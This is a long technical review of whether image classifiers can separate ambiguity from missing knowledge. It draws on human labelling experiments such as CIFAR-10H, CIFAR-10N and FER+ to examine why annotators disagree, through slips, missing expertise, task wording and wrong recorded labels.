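Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the entanglement is less severe than the 2024 results suggested, at least when the target is the spread of plausible answers. This may not hold for image classification. Their methods predicted a quantity, and a network that does this can output its best guess and a noise estimate as separate numbers. A classifier usually outputs only probabilities, which must express both.

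A more direct check would raise one kind of uncertainty and see whether the estimate of the other changes. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes such a check, which randomly replaces 10% to 50% of the training labels in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ideally, only the aleatoric estimate would rise, but even a perfect epistemic estimate should rise somewhat because noisy labels also make the true probabilities harder to learn, as in the example of the 100 labels. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) objects to an earlier use of random label flips on street scenes because a simple rule added to the network's output could capture the flips completely, which makes them a poor substitute for real ambiguity.

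### Ambiguous faces and damaged faces

The best case for the split in image classification comes from facial expressions, which people often disagree about. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained an ensemble of five large image networks on FER+. They hoped a system could report ambiguous faces along with their ambiguity, and pass pictures that are damaged or unlike the training data to a person.

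The aleatoric score's rank correlation with the annotators' disagreement was 0.657, and the epistemic score's was 0.586. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, but it is small. The epistemic score is supposed to measure only missing knowledge, yet it predicted human disagreement nearly as well as the aleatoric score, which was designed for that purpose. Singh and Pakrashi's eight networks show a similar pattern. On FER+, vote entropy had a correlation of 0.572 with the networks' average entropy and 0.421 with disagreement between the labels they chose. On CIFAR-10H, the correlations were 0.363 and 0.315. Their measure of disagreement is cruder than the epistemic term because it is zero whenever all eight networks choose the same label, however much their probabilities differ.

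Inoshita and Ueno measured how often a randomly chosen damaged picture of a face scores higher than a randomly chosen intact one. Guessing gives 0.5. The epistemic score, which is supposed to be better at detecting damage, averaged 0.599, barely above the aleatoric score's 0.587. At the highest damage level, the epistemic score averaged 0.699 over five types of damage. It did worse than an ordinary network's confidence when something covered the centre of the face.

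Inoshita and Ueno argue that small differences are enough to be useful. When they set the epistemic threshold to reject 70% of the damaged pictures, the system kept 18% of the ambiguous intact faces, compared with 9.8% when it used a single network's confidence. They base their claim of a 1.8-fold improvement on this comparison. But rejecting 70% of all pictures at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces, so both methods did worse than chance at this task. Ambiguous faces therefore tended to get higher epistemic scores than damaged ones, which is the opposite of what the split is supposed to produce.

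The split looked better in extreme cases. On 176 pictures with no face, the average epistemic score more than doubled, and the score separated these pictures from faces with a success rate of 0.754. On 81 faces marked "unknown", the average aleatoric score also more than doubled. The epistemic score hardly changed on a second collection of ordinary faces (success rate 0.538). Inoshita and Ueno call this desirable selectivity, since the pictures were similar to the training set. But the ensemble was only about 71% accurate on that collection, compared with 86% on FER+. Some of that drop may come from differences in how the two collections define expressions, but if any of it reflects missing knowledge, the epistemic score mostly failed to detect it.

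### Difficulty inside the network

All these methods start from a network's output, but Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, looked at how the answer develops inside the network. A deep network processes a picture in a series of layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers. After each layer, they found the thirty training pictures with the most similar numbers and noted the most common category among them. The *prediction depth* is the first layer from which this category matches the network's final answer and no longer changes. The category may match from the first layer for a typical clock, but keep changing until the last layer for a confusing picture.

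Prediction depth is a fairly stable property of a picture. It was similar across networks with different random seeds, and more similar between networks of related design than between those of unrelated design. Pictures with shallow depth were also learned earlier in training and classified correctly more often. Baldock and colleagues trained 25 networks on the same data and found that a picture's depth in one network predicted how well the other 24 agreed on it. So depth partly measures the same thing as disagreement in an ensemble, but takes only one network to compute.

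What it adds is a comparison between two roles that the same picture can play. A network can meet a picture during training, with its label, or afterwards as a new picture. Baldock and colleagues describe three extreme types of difficulty on this basis:

- A picture with a shallow depth when new but a deep one when it was in the training set looks mislabelled. The network quickly arrives at an answer that conflicts with the recorded label.
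- A picture with a deep depth when new but a shallow one after training is easy only once the label is given.
- A picture with a deep depth in both roles remains ambiguous to the network with or without its label.

The second type resembles missing knowledge and the third resembles ambiguity, though Baldock and colleagues did not compare them with annotators' votes. The third type might also include rare, complicated pictures that stay difficult after training but are not ambiguous to a person who knows the subject. Some pictures of the first type had a shallow depth and a consistent answer across 250 networks that did not match the recorded label. Disagreement between the networks is close to zero on such pictures whether the label is wrong or all the networks have learned the same mistake, so an ensemble's disagreement cannot distinguish the two cases.

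### More than one label for each picture

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, trace the difficulty of separating the two kinds of uncertainty to the training data. Suppose a network looks at X-rays and gives a large group of them a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan in the group might be a toss-up, or half might clearly show a fracture that needs a cast and half clearly not, with the network unable to tell which is which. With one label per scan, half the labels are "cast" and half are "no cast" in both cases. If the network can't tell the scans in the group apart, no amount of such data will reveal which case applies.

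A second, independent opinion on each scan shows whether the scans are toss-ups or clear. The two doctors will disagree on about half the scans if all are toss-ups, and on none if all are clear. The same test works for a group of pictures that a network labels "cat" with a probability of 60%. If each picture is a 60/40 toss-up between cat and dog, two independent labels will differ 48% of the time, but if 60% of the pictures are clear cats and 40% are clear dogs, the labels will never differ. The rate of disagreement within pictures measures the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the variation between pictures that the network treats alike is the epistemic part.

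Ahdritz and colleagues turned this into a correction for existing networks. They proved that if the correction is exact, the aleatoric estimate for a picture equals the true average aleatoric uncertainty over all pictures that receive the same prediction. They tested it on CIFAR-10H, with a network trained on 45,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. They sorted pictures into 100 groups by predicted category and confidence, used half of the CIFAR-10H pictures to learn how votes vary within each group, and tested the result on the other half. The estimates became more accurate as they used more votes per picture, with a clear benefit from going beyond two.

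The pictures at the two extremes fit the theory. Those with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops, and people found them relatively easy. Those with the largest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly of poor quality, and annotators disagreed about them. This is closer to a working split than anything the entropy formula has achieved on pictures with only one label each. However, the amount of data the correction needs grows steeply with the number of categories and the number of labels per picture. The guarantee also applies to groups of pictures, so it can't show that any single picture is ambiguous.

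Like the error floors estimated from votes, the correction counts every disagreement as aleatoric, whatever caused it. One of the pictures with the highest estimated aleatoric uncertainty shows a cat in a person's arms. The annotators had disagreed about it, but Ahdritz and colleagues did not find it ambiguous. They suggest that the network had picked up something about the votes that is not obvious to the eye. The annotators may equally have been unsure whether to name the cat, or some may have clicked the wrong button.

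## How labelling experiments measure ambiguity, and which images people find ambiguous

Vote entropies and error floors are both calculated from annotators' labels, so they depend on what the annotators saw, what they were asked to do and how many took part. For CIFAR-10, nearly all the evidence comes from one experiment.

### Fifty-one votes on every picture

For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 Mechanical Turk workers, who made 511,400 judgments. Each worker sorted 20 pictures from each of the ten categories. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) describes the procedure. Workers first practised on three blocks of 20 training pictures and had to repeat any block on which they scored below 75%. In the main task, pictures appeared one at a time with the ten labels in a ring around them, and the worker clicked a label.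 The instructions asked for both speed and accuracy but set no time limit. The order of the labels differed between workers, so a habit of clicking near the top of the ring would not favour any category.

After every 20 pictures, Peterson and colleagues showed workers an obvious one as an attention check. They excluded the 14 workers who got fewer than 75% of these checks right, which left an average of 51 votes per picture (range 47 to 63). With about ten checks per worker, this rule catches people who click at random but not those who are occasionally careless. Someone who mislabels one picture in ten still has a 93% chance of passing.

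Peterson and colleagues wanted small images because people disagree more about them. CIFAR-10 also contains more borderline cases than datasets limited to good examples of each category. Battleday and colleagues compare low resolution to removing information from an image and adding noise. Low resolution suits a study of aleatoric uncertainty because no viewer, however expert, can see details that were lost when a photograph was shrunk.

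However, the workers saw the thumbnails enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels, by a program that fills in the colours between the original pixels. Enlarging a picture adds no information about the animal or vehicle, so it leaves p(y|x) unchanged, but Battleday and colleagues report that it makes most of the pictures identifiable. People would presumably have disagreed more about the thumbnails at their original size. So the votes depend on how the experimenters displayed a picture as well as on its pixels.

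### From votes to a number

Suppose 36 of 51 annotators label a picture "cat" and 15 label it "dog". The shares are 0.71 and 0.29, and the vote entropy is

0.71 × log₂(1/0.71) + 0.29 × log₂(1/0.29) = 0.87 bits.

Singh and Pakrashi divide the entropy by its maximum, which is log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, for ten categories. The result ranges from 0 to 1, and this picture scores 0.26. The table gives scores for some other splits.

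| Votes | Entropy (bits) | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 for one label | 0 | 0 |
| 50 and 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 49 and 2 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 36 and 15 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 26 and 25 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 17, 17 and 17 | 1.58 | 0.48 |

A score of 0.30 is the highest that a picture can get if all its votes go to two labels. A score of 1 would require votes spread evenly over every label, from airplane to truck.

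Vote entropy also does not depend on the recorded label. If all 51 annotators called a deer a horse, the entropy would be zero and the picture would count as perfectly clear. Something similar occurs in CIFAR-10H, where Battleday and colleagues report that annotators matched the recorded label 95% of the time on average, but as low as 0% for individual pictures.

The 36–15 split is a sample of how such workers would vote. The standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of the share for "cat" is the square root of 0.71 × 0.29 / 51, or 0.06, so the share among all such workers is probably between 0.58 and 0.83. With only three votes, the standard error would be 0.26. All three annotators would agree 38% of the time, and in those cases the picture would look unambiguous. The average entropy over many panels of three would be 0.57 bits instead of 0.87, so small panels make pictures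 look less ambiguous than they are.

### Cats, deer and other divisive pictures

People disagree very little about most CIFAR-10 images. The average score that Singh and Pakrashi calculated for CIFAR-10H is 0.075, about what an image would score if two of 51 annotators disagreed with the rest. When Battleday and colleagues sorted the images into three bands by entropy, about 8,800 fell into the lowest band, 1,000 into the middle one and 200 into the highest. Even in the highest band, the votes for an image seldom covered more than five labels.

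The annotators were unanimous on 3,565 of the 10,000 pictures in CIFAR-10H, but the other 64% are not necessarily ambiguous. If every picture were perfectly clear and each annotator clicked the wrong label 2% of the time, about the same share, 36%, would receive 51 identical votes. One or two stray votes are therefore weak evidence of ambiguity, but ten are strong evidence, because at that error rate the chance of ten or more on the same picture is less than one in ten million.

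Deer and cats have the highest average entropy of the ten categories. Singh and Pakrashi found that when people disagree about an image, the second most common label is usually a related category, such as "horse" for a deer or "dog" for a cat. Battleday and colleagues list the same two pairs among the most confused, along with automobiles and trucks. They also show images of a boat and a bird that people were unsure about.

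The dissenting votes cluster on the category that looks most similar. Because the labels were shuffled, votes that were mostly slips would have scattered over all nine wrong categories, so something about the pictures must prompt them. However, the clustering fits both explanations of hard images. People would split their votes between deer and horse if shown a brown smudge that could be either, but also if shown a clear outline of a deer when they were unsure how the two animals differ.

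People disagree far more about facial expressions than about CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. On FER+, Singh and Pakrashi found an average score of 0.247. This is equivalent to 0.74 bits, compared with 0.25 bits for CIFAR-10H. Bits make the comparison easier because FER+ has eight categories instead of ten. The annotators were unanimous on only 28% of the faces, even though each face had at most ten votes and small panels are more likely to be unanimous. They disagreed most about contempt, disgust and fear. When they were split over sadness or contempt, the other votes tended to go to "neutral".

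### Asking people how sure they are

*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives an extreme case of the problem with letting each annotator choose only one label. If every annotator is 51% sure of one category and 49% sure of another, they all choose the first, so the vote is unanimous and its entropy is zero.

Applied to people, the entropy formula for ensembles splits the entropy of their averaged probabilities into their average individual doubt and the differences between them. If thirty people are certain an image shows a cat and twenty are certain it shows a dog, their probabilities average 60/40. That average has an entropy of 0.97 bits, all of it from differences between people. If all fifty instead put the probability of a cat at 60%, the entropy is the same but comes entirely from individual doubt. Only the first group would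 be sure to split 30–20 if each person had to choose one label. Researchers treat the entropy of such votes as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which is odd because confident disagreement like the first group's would count as epistemic in an ensemble of networks.

Collins and colleagues asked people for their probabilities directly. They recruited 248 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific and showed each person 27 pictures from the CIFAR-10 test set, two of which were repeats. For each picture, participants named the most probable label and gave it a probability from 0 to 100. They could do the same for a second label, and they ticked any labels that were definitely wrong. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, Collins and colleagues spread the remaining 10% over the labels the person had not ruled out. Two labels were usually enough, since annotators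 had chosen no more than two for about 77% of the pictures in CIFAR-10H. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, has 6,200 answers on 1,000 pictures, including the 886 that CIFAR-10H annotators disagreed about most.

Collins and colleagues averaged the answers for each picture and compared the entropy of the average with the vote entropy in CIFAR-10H. The correlation was 0.596, so the two methods agree only moderately about which pictures are ambiguous. With about six people per picture, chance accounts for some of the mismatch. The rest could come from doubts that people can't express with a single click, or from the choice of participants. Collins and colleagues did not exclude people for low accuracy alone, and their participants put the recorded label first about 84% of the time.

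Giving this extra detail took participants a median of 32 seconds per picture, compared with about 1.8 seconds for CIFAR-10H workers on the same pictures. Six answers therefore took about 190 seconds of work, twice as long as 51 CIFAR-10H clicks. The method would also be hard to use with hundreds of categories, since nobody could go through them all to rule labels out.

Stated probabilities also have problems. Collins and colleagues point out that "50%" may mean different things to different people. They also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so some answers may combine a person's own doubt with a guess about how others would label the image. And people can report only the doubt they are aware of. Someone who confidently mistakes a lynx for a house cat will give "cat" 100%, just as someone looking at a real house cat would.

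### Stills from videos

People usually publish photographs that show their subject clearly, so collections of photographs contain few ambiguous ones. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, looked for ambiguity in videos instead. A wedding video, for example, may contain frames of a car park or an empty hall, which people would be unlikely to publish as pictures of a wedding. The researchers collected 100 videos for each of 20 kinds of event, mostly from YouTube, and took six dissimilar frames from each video to create SQUID-E, a collection of 12,000 stills.

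Mechanical Turk workers rated 1,800 of the stills, which came from six kinds of event. They moved a slider between 0% and 100% to show how likely a still was to come from a video of a particular event, such as a wedding. A rating of 50% meant that a wedding and some similar event were equally likely. Each still received six ratings, 10,800 in all. Sanders and colleagues first ran a pilot to find careful workers, and looked for telltale mistakes such as rating a completely black picture above 5%.

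Sanders and colleagues knew what each video showed, so they had a correct answer even for stills that do not contain enough information to determine it. This let them distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct answers. The votes in CIFAR-10H allow that distinction only to the extent that the recorded labels are correct.

Sanders and colleagues also measured how consistent the ratings are. The rank correlation between different people's ratings was 0.673. Five months later, five of the most active workers each rated 60 of their earlier stills again, and their new ratings had an average correlation of 0.788 with their old ones. So two people with the same knowledge and habits would probably still give noticeably different ratings. Sanders and colleagues conclude that part of the disagreement between people comes from this variation in each person's own ratings, and that the lower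 correlation between different people reflects real differences among them. The comparison is rough because only five people took part. CIFAR-10H doesn't allow a similar comparison, because its workers each went through their set of pictures only once.

The other stills on the screen have a small effect on how people rate each one. In one version of the task, all six stills came from videos of the same kind of event. In the other, three came from a similar event, such as birthday parties alongside weddings. The share of stills with an average rating of at least 95% was 16% in the first version and 19% in the second. A more serious weakness is that each still received only six ratings, which Sanders and colleagues acknowledge is too few to capture the distribution of human judgments. Six ratings can show that people are unsure about a still on average, but not reliably whether most of them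 are doubtful or whether they split into two groups confident in opposite answers.

### One label at a time

ImageNet has a thousand categories, too many to arrange in a ring around a picture. Its makers searched the internet for pictures of each category and asked Mechanical Turk workers which ones showed it. They kept only pictures that a convincing majority had selected, which removed many ambiguous ones before anyone could study them.

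Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated this process to build new test sets. Their workers saw a grid of 48 candidate pictures with the name and definition of one category, and clicked every picture they thought belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each grid, and a picture's *selection frequency* is the share of them who clicked it. The average was only 0.71 for pictures in ImageNet's own test set, even though they had all passed the original check.

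A low selection frequency does not always mean that a picture is ambiguous. A worker who overlooks one picture among 48 counts as having rejected it, just like one who looked closely and decided against it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, used the same interface but screened the workers, changed the mix of pictures in each grid and had 40 people see each picture. The average for ImageNet pictures rose to 0.85. Since the pictures were no clearer than before, about half of the apparent doubt in the first experiment depended on who did the task and how the experimenters set it up. Engstrom and colleagues mention an earlier study in which admitting only workers with a good record cut the share of inattentive workers from 33% to less than 1%.

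A high selection frequency also doesn't prove that a picture has a single correct label. Annotators check each grid for one category, so nearly everyone could select the photograph of the cluttered desk when the category is desk, and again when it is screen or mug. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that, even within a subgroup of its annotators, more than 70% of pictures had another label that people selected at least half as often as the official one. This measures how many labels people accept for a picture, whereas CIFAR-10H measures which label they choose when allowed only one. A person may be entirely sure what is in a photograph and still have to pick between two correct names for it.

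Engstrom and colleagues also found that choosing pictures by their votes can make a test set seem clearer than it is. Recht and colleagues had tried to make a new test set as clear to people as the original by picking new pictures with matching selection frequencies. In their own data, the new set was slightly clearer, with a selection frequency of 0.73 against 0.71. When Engstrom and colleagues collected fresh votes, it was less clear, at 0.81 against 0.85. Each picture had only about ten votes in Recht and colleagues' data, so some of the new ones had matched by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare these pictures to fair coins that happen to land heads ten times in a row, which only more tosses could distinguish from coins that always land heads.

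Any list of the most ambiguous pictures in a collection will include some that are there because of a few chance votes. New annotators would, on average, disagree less about the pictures on the list. The effect is modest with 51 votes per picture and large with ten.

### How long people need to look

*How hard can it be?* (2017) measures an image's difficulty by the time people need to decide whether it contains a given kind of object. It uses response times collected from online workers for 11,540 photographs in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The paper lists clutter, obstructions, and the number, size and position of objects among the possible causes of delay. A small bottle on a crowded kitchen shelf takes a while to find, but once found it is plainly a bottle. Response time therefore includes search time, which has little to do with whether an image fits more than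 one label.

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, removed most of the need to search for the object by cropping each photograph around it. They used 4,771 pictures of household objects, half of them originally drawn from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that people took in their own homes. Each picture appeared for one of six durations, from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds, followed by a meaningless pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain. Participants then had unlimited time to choose one of 50 labels. Seven Mechanical Turk workers saw each picture at each duration, giving 200,382 judgments. The *minimum viewing time* of a picture is the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers named it correctly.

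Most of the pictures were easy by this measure. Those that needed longer viewing tended to show unusual examples, awkward lighting or partly hidden objects, and some were blurred. But Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between viewing times and existing annotations of ImageNet pictures for features such as pose and lighting.

To check the online results, Mayo and colleagues had 12 people classify 200 of the pictures in a laboratory. With 10 seconds to look, participants were almost always right, even about the hardest pictures. Those pictures were therefore slow to recognise for some reason other than missing information in the pixels or gaps in the viewers' knowledge. This result doesn't show that ambiguity is rare in general, because the researchers had chosen 50 familiar categories that are easy to tell apart, and photographs much sharper than those in CIFAR-10.

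The online workers were about ten percentage points less accurate than the laboratory group at 10 seconds, which Mayo and colleagues attributed to distraction. In an ordinary vote, errors from distraction would look like disagreement about the images.

Some pictures take people a long time to recognise even when there is nothing to search for. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) studied "minimal images", small fragments of photographs that people can still recognise but that become unrecognisable if reduced any further. People recognise a full picture of an object after seeing it for 50 milliseconds, but they needed far longer, in some cases seconds, to do equally well on minimal images. The study suggests that viewers spend this time working out the parts inside the fragment and comparing them with what they remember of the object. A person can therefore be unsure at first even when the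 picture contains enough information and they have all the knowledge needed to interpret it.

This matters for CIFAR-10H, whose pictures are also close to the limit of what people can recognise. Its workers could look for as long as they liked, but the instructions asked them to be quick, and they were paid the same however long they took. For the pictures that Collins and colleagues reused, most of which had divided the workers, the median response time was 1.8 seconds, including moving the mouse and clicking. Haste may have caused some of the disagreement. Nobody can tell how much from the votes alone, but repeating the experiment and requiring workers to look at each picture for ten seconds would give an estimate.

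## Why annotators disagree: ambiguity, missing knowledge, slips and the wording of the task

Annotators can disagree for several reasons, including haste, but researchers often treat all disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty. According to *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), inconsistency among experts "directly reflects the irreducible ambiguity in the labeling task". If that is right, an image should divide annotators in much the same way regardless of who they are, what they are paid or how the question is worded.

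*A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) lists four sources of labelling errors from earlier research: too little information in the image, too little expertise, slips, and subjective judgement. *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* (Gala, 2026) adds the definition of the categories and the design of the labelling tool. Of these sources, only the lack of information in the image would remain if perfect annotators answered a perfectly clear question.

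Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Is one annotation enough?*, also separate mistakes, which other people can correct, from ambiguity caused by poor images, vague instructions or subjective interpretation. But they often can't tell what produced a given label, so they use "noisy" and "ambiguous" as synonyms and count both as aleatoric uncertainty. That makes the common assumption true by definition, and a careless click on a sharp photograph then adds to the photograph's uncertainty. In the ten image collections they studied, the share of labels that agreed with the majority ranged from 65% for photographs of pigs' tails to 95% for CIFAR-10H. Workers who knew the subject well graded the tails by severity of injury, but they still often disagreed, perhaps because injuries have no natural boundary between one grade and the next.

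### Dogs and household objects

ImageNet is useful for studying missing knowledge because it mixes everyday objects with 118 breeds of dog. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes a year-long experiment in which five of the researchers trained themselves as labellers. They practised on groups of easily confused categories, such as the terriers or the monkeys, with immediate feedback. They also wrote a 400-page guide and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. Each then labelled 2,000 new pictures, choosing from all thousand categories with the guide and 100 example pictures per category at hand. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label the researchers considered valid for the picture, so "screen" could be correct even when the official label was "desk".

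The best labeller got more than 99% of the object pictures right. The five labellers' average error rate, calculated from the published accuracies, was about one in five for dogs and one in sixty for objects. All five mislabelled the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey.

Most of the dog photographs probably contained enough information to identify the breed. The best network in the comparison mislabelled only about one dog in twelve, so it must have used something in the pictures that the people missed, although part of its advantage could come from quirks in how ImageNet's makers found their photographs. After training, the group also changed the labels of 239 of the 2,000 pictures, which three of the five annotators had reviewed about a year earlier. Shankar and colleagues attribute the changes to a much better knowledge of fine distinctions.

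Some of the difficulty would remain even for experts. Shankar and colleagues point out that a photograph may not be enough to identify a mixed-breed dog. They also show an image labelled as a lakeshore that could just as well be a seashore. Some categories are themselves disputed. Entomologists, for example, disagree about whether tiger beetles are a kind of ground beetle.

The experiment measured errors rather than disagreement, and the labellers also decided which answers were valid, so any mistake they all shared counted as correct. Still, if people with this much training get a fifth of the dogs wrong, untrained workers who disagree about a terrier probably don't know the breeds well enough. Not knowing breeds should matter much less in CIFAR-10, which has a single category for dogs.

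### Asking the same physician four times

A single round of votes doesn't show whether the people who chose "dog" would choose it again. Cha and Lee (2021), in *Human Uncertainty Inference via Deterministic Ensemble Neural Networks*, asked 64 physicians to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays in one set, and fluid in the lungs from pneumonia in another. Fifty X-rays in each set came up four times, on different days so that the physicians would not remember their earlier answers. The physicians saw each X-ray for five seconds, chose one of the two answers and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The prizes rewarded high confidence in correct answers and low confidence in wrong ones. The physicians also had to agree not to study chest X-rays during the experiment.

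Cha and Lee treated a confidence of 0 as even odds and 100 as certainty. They then applied the entropy formula for ensembles to each physician's four answers, as if each day's answer came from a different network. The table shows this calculation for three imaginary physicians.

| Four answers about one X-ray | Average odds | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
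| "Abnormal" every time, confidence 80 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| "Abnormal" twice and "normal" twice, confidence 80 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Confidence 0 every time | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the experiment, physicians who gave inconsistent answers about an X-ray had a high epistemic term for it, largely because changing a confident answer automatically raises that term. Inconsistency was only weakly related to the aleatoric term, which depends solely on how much doubt the physicians reported. This second result is more informative because it shows that their stated doubt was a poor guide to whether they would give the same answer on another day.

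The names of the two terms don't fit people very well. A physician's knowledge hardly changed from one session to the next, so a changed answer need not point to missing knowledge. A novice may waver between two diagnoses, but so may an expert if the X-ray fits both. Asking the same people again can separate this wavering from lasting differences between them.

Suppose annotator *i* calls the blurred animal a cat with probability *q*ᵢ on any given day, and the average of these probabilities is *q̄*. Then

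- two answers from different people differ with probability 2*q̄*(1 − *q̄*), and
- two answers from the same person differ, on average, with a probability that is lower by twice the variance of *q*ᵢ.

If *q̄* is 0.6, two people give different answers 48% of the time. If repeated answers from the same person also differ 48% of the time, everyone has the same 60% chance of saying "cat". If they never differ, 60% of people always say "cat" and 40% always say "dog". If they differ 20% of the time, lasting differences between people account for the other 28 percentage points.

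A lasting difference can still have several causes. Cha and Lee found that the physicians differed in their knowledge of chest imaging and in their threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal. One physician may miss a sign that others notice, while another sees the same ambiguity as everyone else but habitually calls doubtful X-rays abnormal. Comparing the answers with a correct diagnosis would help distinguish these causes. Cha and Lee collected votes from radiologists for that purpose but did not use them in the analysis.

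### Two groups of workers on the same platform

The clearest evidence about slips comes from a second set of labels for CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10N. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had 747 Mechanical Turk workers label the 50,000 training pictures, with three workers for each picture. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) gives accuracies of 82.8%, 81.9% and 82.4% for the three sets of labels. The figure for CIFAR-10H is about 95%. Both groups labelled pictures from the same collection, so the pictures alone can't explain why one group made more than three times as many mistakes.

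Wei and colleagues wanted to capture the mistakes that occur in ordinary labelling, so they did not check workers' accuracy, unlike in CIFAR-10H, and rejected only those whose answers followed a fixed pattern. They paid 3 cents for ten pictures, compared with 7.5 cents in CIFAR-10H, set a two-minute limit for the ten and gave a bonus to workers who completed many tasks.

Time pressure was probably not the main cause of the extra mistakes, because the workers averaged 47 seconds for ten pictures, no faster than in CIFAR-10H. Picture size may have mattered more. The CIFAR-10H workers saw enlarged thumbnails, whereas Wei and colleagues describe their pictures as 32 by 32 pixels and mention enlargement only for CIFAR-100. If the workers saw the pictures at that size, some of the 13-percentage-point gap comes from poor viewing conditions rather than carelessness.

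A comparison within CIFAR-10N avoids this problem. Wei and colleagues divided the pictures at random into ten batches of 5,000, with the same pay, time limit and interface for each. Random batches of this size contain almost the same mix of easy and hard pictures. Yet all three workers agreed on 70% of the pictures in one batch and only 40% in another. Wei and colleagues suspect that the second batch attracted more people who deliberately submitted poor answers. Estimating p(y|x) from that batch's votes alone would make CIFAR-10 seem far more ambiguous than it is.

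The mistakes were also spread over many pictures. At least one of the three labels was wrong for 40% of the pictures. This share would have been about 18% if all three labels had been wrong on the same pictures, and about 44% if the mistakes had fallen at random.

Even so, the workers were not simply clicking at random. They confused trucks with automobiles 25% to 30% of the time, and they favoured "horse" over "deer". Wrong labels that cluster on a similar category are therefore weaker evidence of ambiguity than they seem, because inattentive people also confuse similar-looking categories most easily.

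Majority voting cut the error rate from about 18% to 9%, since independent slips tend to cancel out. Voting helped less when Wei and colleagues tried out the task for CIFAR-100, whose hundred categories include several kinds of tree and small mammal. Extra votes don't correct a mistake that most people make, and workers there often lacked the biological knowledge they needed and confused, for example, aquatic mammals with fish.

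### What the question asks for

Careful, well-informed people may still disagree if they understand the question differently. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* examines this with 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The researchers first asked workers about one label at a time, as ImageNet's makers had done, for example whether a picture contained a monastery. They then showed new workers all the plausible labels for a picture together and asked them to choose one for each object and identify the main object.

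More than a fifth of the pictures (2,156) contained at least two objects from ImageNet's categories. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the official label. An annotator who answers "military uniform" when the official label is "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, may have seen the helmet clearly.

The first question also led workers to accept mutually exclusive labels. For nearly 40% of the pictures, they selected some other label at least as often as the official one. Even when they saw only one object, they sometimes accepted as many as ten labels. They accepted far fewer when they could compare the labels side by side. Someone shown a large white dog may well answer yes to "Is this a kuvasz?" and then to "Is this a Great Pyrenees?" without learning that the two are alternatives.

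Some ImageNet categories are hardly distinct, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook computer". The networks in the study did no better than chance at telling such pairs apart. Merging the two categories in each pair would remove the disagreement, but looking harder at the picture or learning more about the objects would not.

Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, kept the pictures and labels the same but changed the wording of the question. Professional annotators in the United States, Canada and India first said whether a label such as "bird" or "chopsticks" applied to a picture. A second group saw the picture with a computer's answer and judged whether the computer was right. Parrish and colleagues counted the result as a clear yes or a clear no if at least 66% of annotators gave that answer, and as ambiguous otherwise. The result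 changed for 35.8% of the 8,326 combinations of picture and label. Only 15 combinations switched between a clear yes and a clear no, but just over half of those that were ambiguous under the direct question became clear when annotators judged the computer's answer.

Other things changed along with the wording. The second group consisted of different people, had written guidelines and included no Canadians, and some of them may have deferred to the computer. People had picked the pictures in a competition to find mistakes by image networks, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary photographs. The figures still show that a picture can be "ambiguous" under one procedure and not under another.

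The annotators could also answer "unsure", and for about 2,000 combinations this was the most common answer. Typical examples were a meal that might have been a Thanksgiving dinner and people in white coats who might have been physicians. Most people recognised that they couldn't tell from the picture, which is better evidence of ambiguity than a split between confident answers. Drawings raised a different problem. For one drawing of a bird, most American annotators accepted the label "bird", most Canadians rejected it and all the Indian annotators were unsure. They could presumably all see what the drawing showed, so the difficulty was in deciding whether "bird" includes pictures of birds.

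### When the recorded label is wrong

An image can also seem hard because its recorded label is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used networks to flag examples whose recorded label looked doubtful. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether each flagged example matched the recorded label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. The recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it alone.

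By this standard, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The rate was about 6% in ImageNet (2,916 pictures) and 0.54% in CIFAR-10 (54 pictures). These are minimum figures because the workers saw only the pictures that the networks had flagged. In CIFAR-10, for example, the workers corrected one label from "cat" to "frog".

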